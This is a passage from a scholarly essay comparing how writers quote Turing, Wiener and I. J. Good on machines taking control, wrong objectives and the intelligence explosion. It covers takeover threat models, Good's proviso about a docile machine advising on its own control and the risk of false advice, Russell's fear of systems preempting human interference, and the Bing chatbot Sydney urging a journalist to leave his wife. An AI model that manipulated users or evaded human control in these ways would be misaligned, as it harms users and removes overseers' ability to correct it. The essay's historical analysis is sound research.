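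Proudfoot keeps all of Turing's hedges about time but leaves out "much closer" and his mention of anxiety. She also presents the pigs and rats as Turing's dry reply to newspapers that had protested at a prediction of his in The Times. He made that prediction in 1949, two years before the talk, and in the talk he uses the animals to introduce the contrast with machines.

Oxford University Press' blog essay *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues for the same reading more forcefully and less carefully. It says that Turing signalled his irony by citing *Erewhon*, and then quotes the line about the pig and the rat. Turing cited *Erewhon* in the Manchester talk and mentioned the pig and the rat in the BBC talk, so he could not have meant the citation as a signal about that line. The essay also says Turing called the prospect "remote", but omits the other half of the phrase.

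| Part of the BBC passage | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Wilks | Proudfoot | Oxford University Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the pig or the rat" | left out | left out | kept | kept |
| "much closer" | left out | left out | left out | left out |
| "If it comes at all" | left out | left out | kept | left out |
| "within the next millennium" | left out | left out | kept | left out |
| "remote" | left out | left out | kept | kept |
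| "but not astronomically remote" | left out | left out | kept | left out |
| "can give us anxiety" | kept | kept | left out | left out |

All four left out "But this new danger is much closer", although the dispute depends largely on that sentence. Without it, the comparison with pigs and rats makes the fear look ridiculous. The sentence makes the comparison a reason to take machines more seriously than pigs, because the animals' intelligence has barely changed and Turing did not expect the same of machines.

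### What *Erewhon* says about machines

The main evidence of irony in the Manchester talk is the reference to Samuel Butler, which Russell cut. Butler published *Erewhon* anonymously in 1872. Its title is an anagram of "nowhere". History of Information's *In his Novel "Erewhon" Samuel Butler Describes Artificial Consciousness* calls it a satirical utopian novel and traces it to letters Butler had written to a New Zealand newspaper. The narrator finds a country where the courts punish people for being ill and thieves are treated as if they were sick.

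The country also has no modern machinery, and the narrator learns why from a treatise called "The Book of the Machines". Its author, a professor of hypothetics, argues that machines are developing far faster than animals ever did and will eventually supplant the human race. People already spend their lives feeding and tending machines, and he thinks they will become more and more dependent until, without any uprising, the machines are the masters and keep people much as people keep domestic animals. The Erewhonians find this so convincing that they destroy every machine introduced in the previous 271 years, a figure reached "after a series of compromises", and forbid all further invention.

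Corneli (2015) points out in *Intelligent Machinery Revisited* that the machines in *Erewhon* never take control, because the people get rid of them first. Turing's wording is consistent with that, since he expected machines to take control "in the way that is mentioned in" the novel, and the novel mentions it as a professor's prediction.

It is unclear how much of this Butler meant. Proudfoot says that he was ridiculing opponents of the machine age. The narrator's phrase for the professor's case, "his reasoning, or unreasoning", supports her reading, as does the 271-year cutoff. Gonçalves reads the chapters as a satire on Darwin that also raises a serious question, whether a complicated enough machine would count as alive. But in the preface to the second edition, Butler denied that he had been laughing at Darwin.

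Some scientists of Turing's time saw more than comedy in the chapters. According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), also by Gonçalves, the American mathematician Claude Shannon thought them "disturbingly prophetic". Butler, like Turing, has since been presented as having warned about AI. In 1863 he called for "war to the death" against machines in one of the newspaper letters behind the novel, and the newsletter Pessimists Archive has republished the letter as *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*.

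Cutting the reference to Butler therefore removes both a clue to Turing's tone and his account of how the machines would take control. "In the way that is mentioned" refers to Butler's novel, where the machines take control by making themselves indispensable. A senator in 2023 who heard only "take control" would more naturally have imagined a system that resists being switched off, which worried Russell but not Butler's professor. A senator who looked up the novel would also have found a precedent that an expert witness would not choose, a country that banned its machines on the advice of one professor.

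Turing's mention of *Erewhon* does not show that he thought the idea was silly. He had been fond of the book since his teens, and his mother thought it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. He also listed "The Book of the Machines" among the references in his 1950 paper.

### The case that Turing was aiming at intellectuals

Gonçalves bases his reading on more than the two talks, following one complaint through Turing's writings from 1947 to 1951. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing divided the people who would work with a computer into "masters", who plan its tasks, and "servants", who feed it cards. He thought the machine would in time replace both. But he said the masters might refuse to be replaced and protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish".

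In a 1948 report, Turing listed objections to intelligent machinery, including people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. He thought this unwillingness was as common among intellectuals as among others, and remarked that intellectuals "have more to lose". His 1950 paper includes a similar objection, "Heads in the Sand", and he thought the feeling behind it was likely to be quite strong in intellectual people. In the Manchester talk, he expected great opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs.

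The audiences also fit this reading. Jones describes the Third Programme, which carried the BBC talk, as an avowedly intellectual station. A typical broadcast in 1949 had about 90,000 listeners, with academics and artists heavily over-represented. The programme that carried the Manchester talk had the philosopher Michael Polanyi as a regular panellist, and he had been among Turing's critics in 1949. Gonçalves compares Turing with David Hume, who also used irony to present ideas to people who found them shocking. If that is right, Turing joked about nervous professors to get them to listen.

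Gonçalves goes further in his 2023 article, suggesting that Turing imagined machines that individual owners would bring up as parents bring up children, and hoped they would help spread power through society. In a 2024 paper, *Passed the Turing Test*, he describes Turing's vision as "in part a warning against our anthropocentrism", our habit of putting humans at the centre of everything.

The complaint about intellectuals is plainly there in the Manchester talk, a few lines before the machines take control. It does not account for the whole passage, though. Turing wrote that machines would outstrip "our feeble powers", and in the BBC talk he said that we would feel humbled "as a species". Neither phrase picks out professors. He also thought that the intellectuals were probably wrong to fear for their jobs, which is an odd thing to say if he hoped that machines would displace them. (Gonçalves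 could answer that spending one's days trying to understand what a machine means would be quite a comedown for a professor.)

The hope of spreading power is an even weaker account of what Turing said in 1951, because he does not mention it in either talk. Gonçalves infers it from remarks Turing made over several years. It may be a good guess about what Turing hoped, but someone quoting the Manchester sentence could not fairly be accused of leaving it out.

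### What a joke can carry

Even if Turing was joking, he may have believed what he said. In June 1949 he told The Times that he did not think anybody could draw the line at sonnets in saying what machines could do, though the comparison was slightly unfair because the best audience for a machine's sonnet would be another machine. The British Medical Journal thought he probably did not mean this too seriously. But the joke makes sense only if a machine can write a sonnet, and the next year, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing imagined a machine discussing a sonnet it had written. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of that paper aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". Another friend, the mathematician Denis Williams, said that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

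A light tone is poor evidence that Turing disbelieved something and no evidence that he believed it, so a reader has to look at the argument around the joke. In the Manchester talk, that argument is mostly serious. Before the last paragraph, Turing said it was his own contention that people could build machines to "simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely", and he spent much of the talk on how to teach one. When he then asked his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that such machines were possible, he was accommodating people who disagreed with him, not expressing his own doubt. His prediction about control is still conditional, and anyone quoting it should keep the condition, but Turing thought the condition could be met.

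The "therefore" before "we should have to expect the machines to take control" also supports the literal reading, because Turing was drawing a conclusion from reasons he had given, however briefly. Proudfoot does not really deny this. She finds "a serious edge to his humor" and calls his refusal of comfort chilling. She disagrees with the advocates mainly about his attitude. She thinks he "seemed almost to welcome" the humiliation, whereas they assume he dreaded it.

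### Whether "warned" is fair

To warn people is to tell them about a possible harm, usually so that they can avoid it. In the BBC talk Turing told people about a possible harm, using the words "danger", "threatens" and "anxiety", and he declined to reassure anyone. Even Gonçalves, the main proponent of the ironic reading, writes in his 2023 article that Turing "warns" of a remote possibility, and in the 2025 paper he writes "as Turing warned" about machines taking over intellectual work.

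Turing ended the BBC talk by recommending the attempt to build a thinking machine, because it "will help us greatly in finding out how we think ourselves". He did not suggest avoiding the harm. The only research he hoped people would leave alone was the effort to give machines human bodies, which he expected to turn out as unpleasant as artificial flowers. In the 1950 paper he had hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". Advocates can fairly cite the BBC talk as a warning of the danger, but not imply that Turing wanted the work slowed or stopped.

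"Warned" is harder to defend for the Manchester talk. Its last paragraph doesn't contain the words "danger" or "anxiety", and the only people it describes as afraid are intellectuals, whom Turing thought were probably mistaken. He wrote that people would have to "expect" machines to take control, so "predicted" is the accurate verb, as long as his condition is included. In his spoken testimony, Russell therefore used "warned", which suits the BBC talk, to introduce a sentence from the Manchester talk. An advocate who wants to say "warned" could quote the BBC talk instead, but the quotation would have to include the word "remote".

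Neither talk shows whether Turing would have minded machines overtaking people. In the 1948 report he wrote that everyone who admitted the possibility of intellectual rivals agreed that it "would be very disagreeable", but he was describing an objection he then dismissed as "purely emotional". He may have shared the feeling and still thought it a bad argument. Someone quoting him can cite him as an expert who expected machines to overtake people, but would be guessing if they added that the prospect frightened him.

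## Wiener's sentence about purpose and the condition cut from it

Norbert Wiener's attitude is easier to establish than Turing's. In his 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener wrote that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations and that in doing so they may be "both effective and dangerous". But he is difficult to quote because his best-known sentence is a long conditional, and people remember the advice in it but not the condition that limits that advice to a certain kind of machine.

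### What the sentence asks for

Wiener's condition is that people are using "a mechanical agency", a machine that acts for them, and "cannot efficiently interfere" with it once they have started it, because it acts so quickly and irreversibly that they "have not the data to intervene" before it finishes. He advises that people in this position "had better be quite sure" that they have put in the purpose they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

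"Quite sure" is a high standard, because hardly anyone states a purpose completely on the first attempt. With most machines, the owner sees the result, stops the machine and tries again, so the mistake does no lasting harm. Wiener's condition limits his advice to machines that don't allow a second attempt. If a writer drops the condition, the advice applies to every machine, and a reader may reasonably take it for a platitude.

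The people in Wiener's sentence fail to intervene because they find out too late, and nothing in it suggests that the machine resists them. Shortly before, he compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves work but who fall over because they cannot feel their body's position. The owner of his imaginary bottle factory could have switched it off at any time during the six months it was ruining him. "Fast" therefore means that the machine acts before the person in charge learns what it is doing, so Wiener's condition can apply even to a machine with an off switch.

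Under the full sentence, people can either make sure the machine's purpose is the one they want, or keep the machine slow, reversible or well enough understood that they can correct it. Wiener thought people's understanding of their machines should develop "pari passu" (at the same pace) with the machines' performance. A quotation that starts at "we had better be quite sure" leaves out the second option.

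In the previous sentence, Wiener made the general point without mentioning speed. He wrote that when two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose, and communicate incompletely about what it is, the results will be "unsatisfactory". This applies to slow machines too, but speed prevents anyone from correcting the result. A writer who wants Wiener's opinion on badly stated goals in general could quote that earlier sentence without cutting anything.

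### Who kept the condition

Kolt (2025), a law professor, makes the fullest use of Wiener's sentence for a policy audience. He quotes all of it in *Governing AI Agents*, which asks how the law should treat AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a technical survey, also quotes the whole sentence, as an early statement of the concern behind AI alignment, the effort to make the goals of AI systems match those of people. 1cademy's *Norbert Wiener's 1960 Warning on AI Alignment*, a page of study notes for a textbook on large language models, has a trimmed version. Critch and Russell (2023) quote only six words in *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies.

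| Part of the sentence | Kolt | *Large Language Model Alignment* | 1cademy | Critch and Russell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cannot efficiently interfere" | kept | kept | kept | left out |
| "once we have started it" | kept | kept | replaced by dots | left out |
| "so fast and irrevocable" | kept | kept | replaced by dots | left out |
| "have not the data to intervene" | kept | kept | replaced by dots | left out |
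| "had better be quite sure" | kept | kept | kept | left out |
| "the purpose put into the machine" | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| "a colorful imitation" | kept | kept | left out | left out |

Critch and Russell quote six words from Wiener in a historical paragraph that also mentions Butler, Turing and Good. A short phrase is enough to show that an idea is old. But the paragraph is about the risk to humanity from "advanced AI systems", and a reader would not guess that Wiener had in mind checkers programs and a bottle factory.

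The 1cademy version uses dots in place of Wiener's explanation of why people could not interfere, so readers have to supply a reason themselves. Because the notes introduce the quotation as a warning about "powerful, autonomous machines", the obvious guess is that the machine is too clever or too strong to stop. The notes also end the sentence at "desire", cutting Wiener's words about an imitation of the purpose without marking the omission.

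*Large Language Model Alignment* quotes Wiener's condition but comments only on making the machine's objectives match human ones. Kolt quotes the condition too, and then discusses goals, saying that an incomplete or inaccurate goal can have undesirable consequences. But he also argues that the usual ways of controlling an agent, such as monitoring, may fail with AI agents that work at "superhuman speed and scale" and make decisions nobody can interpret. This is close to Wiener's condition, put in the terms of agency law. Kolt's footnote directs readers to the refutation that Arthur Samuel published in *Science* later in 1960.

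Stuart Russell used Wiener in *Human Compatible* but left him out of both his written statements to the Senate in 2023. He presented the danger of a wrong objective as the King Midas problem and quoted Turing on losing control. In the July testimony, he also mentioned Samuel's draughts (checkers) program, which "had learned to beat its own creator", as part of the history of AI. The senators therefore received Wiener's argument and his main piece of evidence without his name. Wiener would have been a better authority on wrong objectives than Turing, whose paragraph does not discuss objectives. His warning still differs from Russell's, because Russell expected more intelligent systems to take steps to "preempt human interference", whereas Wiener's machine finishes before anyone knows what it is doing.

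### "Efficiently" and "effectively"

The *Science* article has "cannot efficiently interfere", as do Kolt, the survey and the study notes. The wording "cannot interfere effectively" is a misquotation. Its origin is unclear, but somebody quoting from memory could easily have produced it, because Wiener uses "effective" elsewhere in the article, in phrases such as "effective control" and "effective understanding". The change does little harm and may even help, since a modern reader can take "efficiently" to mean "without wasted effort", when Wiener was talking about acting in time.

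Some variation goes back to the original lecture. TIME covered it on 11 January 1960, four months before the article came out. *Norbert Wiener*, an online collection of quotations, reproduces an extract that refers to the slowness of "our human activities", where *Science* has "our human actions". TIME's headline, "Revolt of the Machines", was a bigger departure, because the machines in Wiener's main examples carry out their instructions rather than revolt.

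### From checkers to war

Wiener began by arguing against the belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. People inferred from this belief that a machine must always stay open to human interference. Wiener conceded that people can perhaps understand any machine they make "sooner or later", but they may need years, and by then the machine may have finished its task. He compared them to a driver who reacts too slowly to brake before the car hits the wall.

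Checkers supplied the evidence. A simple game-playing program gives each legal move a score, which Wiener calls a "figure of merit" in his later book. In the easiest case the score is a weighted sum,

$$M = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n,$$

where each *f* measures something a good player cares about, such as pieces captured or freedom to move, and each *w* says how much it counts. The program plays the move with the highest score. If the weights are fixed, an opponent soon notices how rigid the play is and can keep using the same tricks. A learning program stops from time to time, goes back over the record of past games, and works out which weights would have corresponded best to the games won. It then plays on with those. The programmer chose the features and the rule for adjusting the weights, but not the weights the program ends up with.

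This is how checkers programs learned to beat their own programmers. But Wiener noted that the programs were clumsy in the endgame because they used one strategy throughout. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he described Samuel's program as one that "learns, or at least appears to learn".

A checkers program that beats its maker may surprise him but does no damage, because people only want it to win and the rules define winning exactly. No rules define winning a war that way. Wiener thought it "quite in the cards" that people would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, and the techniques of war would change before anybody had collected the experience. Its makers would have to train it on war games, whose scoring somebody has to invent. If the scoring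 were wrong, the machine could win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

The bottle factory is a smaller example of the same point. Suppose, with invented figures, that the factory sells each bottle for 10 cents, spends 6 cents making it, and can find buyers for a million a month. Making a million bottles earns $40,000. If the machine raises output to two million, the factory takes in only $100,000 but spends $120,000, losing $20,000 a month. The owner notices the problem late because output and profit rise together up to the first million, so the early results look delightful.

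Wiener's comparison with slavery is weaker. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their Roman masters. He added that as machines become more efficient, the catastrophe Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer". But slaves have wishes of their own, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would get any. His examples of the war machine and the bottle factory do not depend on machines having wishes. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, a sceptical article that first appeared in the newsletter Pessimists Archive, summarises the lecture through Butler and the slaves, which makes it sound more like a prophecy of machines outwitting their masters than most of it was.

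At the end of the article, Wiener observed that 50 years in the development of science are like a day in the life of one person, so a scientist can see very little of where the work is going. He denied that people can always justify "the naive assumption" that the faster they rush ahead with new powers, the better. For an advocate of slowing down, this passage is a better authority than anything Turing said in 1951, when he recommended trying to build a thinking machine.

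### Dangerous without being cleverer

Early in the article Wiener wrote that "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence", they may well surpass people in performing tasks. They are faster and more precise, and people may not understand what they did until long after. His warning therefore covers more than superintelligence. The bottle factory needs hardly any intelligence, and somebody who thinks superintelligent machines are impossible cannot reject Wiener's warning on that ground.

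Quotations that begin with the purpose put into the machine omit Wiener's condition, and advocates who group him with Turing and Good make it harder to notice. Russell's best example, the software that chooses what people see on social media, fits Wiener's broader warning, since Russell called such systems "very simple algorithms". If Russell was right that they manipulate their users, they did harm without outthinking anyone.

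Wiener's sentence is too broad to support an argument about extinction by itself. It covers a fast machine with a wrong purpose that does nothing worse than bankrupt a bottle-maker. When Wiener wanted an example that threatened a whole country, he gave the machine control of nuclear weapons.

Wiener also expected people to keep some advantage over machines. He wrote that "for a long time at least" there would be "some level at which the brain is better than the constructed machine". By levels he meant something like choosing a move, choosing a strategy, and judging how much of the record of past games still matters. Machines with a fixed policy were at the lowest level. People were just starting to make machines whose policy improved with learning. He thought the brain was much more efficient than a machine in "the higher areas of logic".

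He also hedged this in the other direction. He wrote that the level at which the brain still outperformed machines might "shift upwards and upwards", saw no specific limit to how far machines could advance, and thought it unsafe to say exactly where the brain was superior. He was careful about chess too, and left the forecasting to his friends. Anyone who quotes Wiener to suggest that machines will soon surpass people in everything goes against the article, and so does a sceptic who quotes him for a permanent human advantage.

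### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program that Wiener later described in his book, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, under Wiener's title with the words "A Refutation" added. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the core of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It does not work by magic and has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

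Samuel knew the program better than Wiener did, and he was right that it had no wishes. That is a good answer to the passage about slaves, and it is also an objection to one of Wiener's stories. Wiener said that tales about magic assume the magic is "literal-minded", but his examples include a hostile genie, the one in the *Arabian Nights* who comes out of the bottle determined to kill the fisherman.

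Samuel's reply does not refute the sentence about purpose, even if he was right that a machine only ever carries out its programmer's intentions and whatever follows from them. The bottle factory's owner asked for maximum output, and the machine supplied it. If machines only carry out what people put into them, people have more reason to be careful about what they put in, as Wiener advised. In "The Monkey's Paw", the W. W. Jacobs story that Wiener retells, a father wishes for £200 and gets exactly what he asked for, as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

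The two men did disagree about what "put in" means. Samuel chose the features his program looked at and the rule by which it adjusted their weights, so in that sense everything it did came from him. But he had not foreseen its moves, or he probably would not have lost to it. Wiener's argument required only that a programmer can determine a machine's behaviour completely without being able to predict it, because stopping a machine in time depends on knowing what it will do. The widely quoted parts of Samuel's reply do not address the argument about speed.

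Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and wrote that people ought in all justice to delegate some problems to machines. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) accused him of developing "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Wiener had died in 1964, and Samuel thought it ironic that he had not lived to see how much computers had benefited people and that his fears had been "largely unjustified".

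The 1981 comment also contains evidence in Wiener's favor. Samuel quotes him as writing in 1952 that the dangers of machines are not those of "an independent will" but those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener had made this point eight years before Samuel told him that a machine has no will. Samuel complained that the 1952 paper underestimated computers. Wiener had expected them to remain severely limited, but they went on to excel at storing and processing information, which he had thought beyond them. This is a fair criticism of Wiener's forecast, but it fits awkwardly with the charge that he was too alarmed.

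Freethink similarly concludes that "Wiener's prophecies didn't come true". Wiener did make predictions that could fail, including mass unemployment and factories "substantially without employees", and Samuel noted in 1981 that nobody had yet fully built the automatic factory. But the sentence about purpose recommends a precaution for people who use a certain kind of machine, and makes no prediction. Twenty years without a disaster could show that the precaution was mistaken only if people had been using such machines carelessly during that time.

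### How much of the modern problem Wiener saw

Wiener had the main idea more than a decade before the article. In 1949 he drafted an essay for the New York Times, but the newspaper's editor turned it down. Freethink quotes the draft's prediction that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". In this line, as in the 1952 remark about stupidities, the danger comes from the person giving the order. Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report.

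Researchers now divide the problem more finely. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) defines outer alignment as giving a system an objective that "captures important variables and is not merely correlated with the true goal". Wiener's "colorful imitation" is a good name for an objective that is merely correlated with the true one, just as output is correlated with profit only until the warehouse fills up. The part of Wiener's sentence closest to current thinking is missing from the study notes that cut those words.

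Wiener did not explain why a small omission should lead to a large disaster. Russell explained it in a passage of *Human Compatible* that Kolt quotes right after discussing Wiener. If people forget to mention something they care about, the system will often find a solution that sets it "to an extreme value". A system that maximizes an objective will give up any amount of what the objective omits for the slightest gain in what it includes. Wiener's unsold bottles are an example, since "maximum productivity" leaves out the cost of making them. Kolt's own example is an AI agent running an online business, which may turn a profit by ethically dubious means because profit is much easier to measure than good conduct.

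*Ten Hard Problems* lists a further requirement, objective robustness, meaning that the system works out what people intend even in conditions very unlike its training. Wiener came close to this idea when he wrote that the techniques of war would change before a machine could gain enough experience of them. But he was explaining why such a machine would have to train on games, and he did not ask what a well-trained machine would do in a war unlike any of those games.

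His phrase "the purpose put into the machine" assumes that somebody puts it there. Samuel assumed the same when he wrote of intentions that the programmer specifies in advance. *Large Language Model Alignment* calls for a system's "inner objectives", as well as its outer ones, to agree with human values, because training may leave a system with goals that nobody chose. Russell had the same worry about large language models. His example for the Senate in July 2023 was Sydney, a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which told the journalist Kevin Roose at length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft's engineers had surely never asked for this, so being sure of the purpose they had put in would not have helped them. The purpose was wrong, but Wiener's condition did not hold, because Microsoft could still intervene. After Roose published the conversation, the company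 limited all chats to five prompts, and the harm went no further.

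## Good's intelligence explosion in books about superintelligence

Unlike Wiener's warning, which covers machines no cleverer than their owners, I. J. Good's famous passage is only about ultraintelligent machines. It is also an argument, so a reader can check each step without knowing who Good was. Writers on superintelligence have often quoted it, but have usually left out the parts that show he wanted somebody to build the machine.

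### The argument in six steps

In the 1965 chapter, Good gives the first five steps below in three sentences and adds the sixth two paragraphs later. The brackets show the confidence he expressed in each step.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". (A definition, which does not claim that anyone can build one.)
2. Designing machines is one of those activities. (Stated as a fact.)
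3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. (Presented as following from steps 1 and 2.)
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. ("Unquestionably".)
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make. (With the proviso that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".)
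6. If people can build a machine with ordinary human abilities, then at double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. ("Fairly probable".)

Good applied the word "unquestionably" only to step 4. He was sure what would happen if somebody had such a machine, but not that anybody would have one. Step 6 is his answer to B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of average intelligence would be a waste of money, but thought that doubling the budget might buy ultraintelligence. He did not explain why the cost would double rather than rise a hundredfold. People who cite Good for the view that superintelligence will soon follow human-level AI are citing something he presented as a guess.

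Step 3 requires the ultraintelligent machine to design machines better than itself, but steps 1 and 2 establish only that it designs better than any person does. The philosopher David Chalmers closed most of this gap in 2010 by reasoning that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer than any person can improve on it. A small gap remains because Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, and people design computers in large teams.

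Good also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that the passage only implies that the process repeats. Good comes closer to saying so in his introduction, where he writes that later machines "will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines".

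### What surrounds the passage

In the first sentence of his chapter, Good says that human survival depends on the "early" construction of an ultraintelligent machine. That makes him awkward to quote in favour of a pause. He does not explain in the introduction what threatens human survival.

Good then took a published estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, which he jokingly called "a megakeynes". He added serious qualifications. He wrote that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do harm on the same scale, and raised the possibility that the human race "will become redundant". These remarks are closer to a warning than the famous paragraph is, but none of the quotations compared below includes them.

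Good's forecast appears in his conclusions, which he called "primarily the opinions of the writer". He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention people need make. He did not repeat his proviso there that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, so people who omit it can cite him as a precedent.

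The forecast also suggests how Good rated the danger in 1965. He thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built and would be the last invention people needed to make. If only a docile machine can be that last invention, his forecast implies that a machine, once built, would more likely than not be docile. Good was a statistician who treated probabilities as degrees of belief, so he probably chose the phrase with care, but he may have left out the condition about docility for brevity.

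Most of the chapter sets out a theory of memory and meaning based on cell assemblies, groups of brain cells that fire together to represent an idea. Good took assemblies from the psychologist Donald Hebb and added smaller groups, which he called subassemblies, whose lingering activity would serve as short-term memory. His argument for an intelligence explosion does not use this theory, and all of it appears in the paragraph that people quote. Readers who see a citation to *Advances in Computers* could easily mistake the explosion for the finding of a technical paper.

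The neglected pages are better evidence of his foresight. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and to have "high linguistic ability". He thought such a network could pick up meaning as a child does, without its designers first solving the problems of semantics. (He also thought miniature radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons.)

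### Barrat's complaint and the books of 2025

James Barrat complained about the omissions in 2013. In the extract from *Our Final Invention*, he quotes the passage up to "need ever make", followed by an ellipsis, and then says that two important ideas, the first sentence of Good's chapter and the proviso about docility, are "almost always" left out. He repeats the last sentence with the proviso emphasised. On his reading, Good did not believe people would know how to control the machine and thought they would have to learn how from the machine itself.

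Good's happy outcome depended on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, but he did not say how to meet that condition. People can rely on a machine's advice about controlling it only if they already have some reason to trust the machine. If it were docile, its advice would be honest but hardly needed, and a machine with other plans could give false advice.

Good expected an intelligence explosion whether or not the machine was docile. His proviso about docility applies only to the claim that people could then stop inventing things. Without the proviso, "last invention" can sound like a promise or a threat, depending on the book's outlook. Barrat's title, *Our Final Invention*, uses this ambiguity. An invention may be the last one people *need* to make because machines will do the rest, or the last because nobody is left to make another.

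In *The intelligence explosion* (2025), Barrat devotes three chapters to Good's idea, from "lighting the fuse" to "countdown". His summary of the book, *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, credits Good with the idea and paraphrases the argument. It omits the forecast, Good's later change of mind, and both of the points whose absence Barrat had complained about. A reader would not learn from it that Good had thought human survival depended on the machine. However, a magazine summary of five "key insights" has little room, and Barrat does explain at length that an AI whose goals differ from people's could be catastrophic.

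Barrat's paraphrase is more cautious than the original in its wording. He writes that a machine "might soon be able to make itself even smarter" and could get caught in a feedback loop, where Good wrote "unquestionably". But the paraphrase is bolder about the starting point, because Barrat's loop starts from a machine as smart as a human, whereas Good's starts from one that far surpasses everybody. Barrat has made the "fairly probable" step part of the main argument.

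The summary also says that Good drew on his code-breaking experience. Barrat wrote in 2013 that "no straight conceptual line" connected Bletchley Park to the intelligence explosion, and traced the idea to Good's later interest in neural networks. The newer account is simpler and lends the idea some of the prestige of the war work.

The other prominent book of 2025 is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had quoted Good's passage on the first page of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), with a full stop after "need ever make", where Good has a comma and the proviso about control. Chalmers had ended his quotation at the same point. The cut is odd for a writer who regards control as the central problem, but Yudkowsky dealt with control in a footnote, where he wrote that whether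 an AI's rise to great power is good or bad depends on its goals. In the sentence after the quotation, he wrote that many people "have since gone on to question Good's unquestionable", so he was not relying on Good's authority either.

The two authors' online supplement, in *Resources for Chapter 1*, lists questions that the book's first chapter answers, including whether machines can become smarter than people and whether there is a practical limit to how smart anything can get. Good assumes the first in his passage and doesn't address the second, so a modern book has to argue for its answers to both, whatever it says about him.

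The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, objected that Yudkowsky never made that case in an interview about the book. When pressed, Newport wrote, people in Yudkowsky's circle fall back on the claim that a slightly smarter AI will build an even smarter one, and so on, which he called "a rhetorical sleight-of-hand". The claim is Good's, without his name. Newport is right that it does not explain how anyone gets the first machine. His evidence has aged badly, though. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to get beyond simple demonstrations, and by September 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

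A reader who described himself as a superintelligence safety researcher replied to Newport in the comments. He wrote that Turing, Good and Wiener were right to worry, but not because they expected superintelligence in 20 years "or even their lifetime". He was wrong about Good, who thought it more likely than not by 2000 and lived until 2009. Leaving out that forecast had made Good seem to be writing about the distant future.

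Academic writers often end their quotation of Good's passage earlier. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), and Ord both stop at "left far behind". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) also stops there and omits the opening definition. The quotation in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as reproduced by Bookmate, continues to the end of the proviso.

| Part of Good's passage | Barrat, 2013 | Yudkowsky | Bostrom | Thorstad | Ord | *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* |
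|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | replaced by dots |
| "unquestionably" | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| "the last invention" | kept | kept | kept | left out | replaced by dots | replaced by dots |
| "provided that the machine is docile enough" | cut, then restored | left out | kept | left out | replaced by dots | replaced by dots |

Ending the quotation at "left far behind" distorts Good's passage least, because it omits both the claim about "the last invention" and the condition attached to it. A writer who quotes "the last invention" also needs to include the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Every writer in the table kept "unquestionably", the word in the passage that has held up worst under examination.

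### Whether Good's change of mind makes the 1965 text a warning

Good wrote his 1998 note about "extinction" in the third person, as a biography to accompany a computing award, and nobody read it out at the ceremony. In the text that Barrat prints, Good attributes his original sentence to the Cold War and says only that he "now suspects" it was wrong. He also wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings", and said that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

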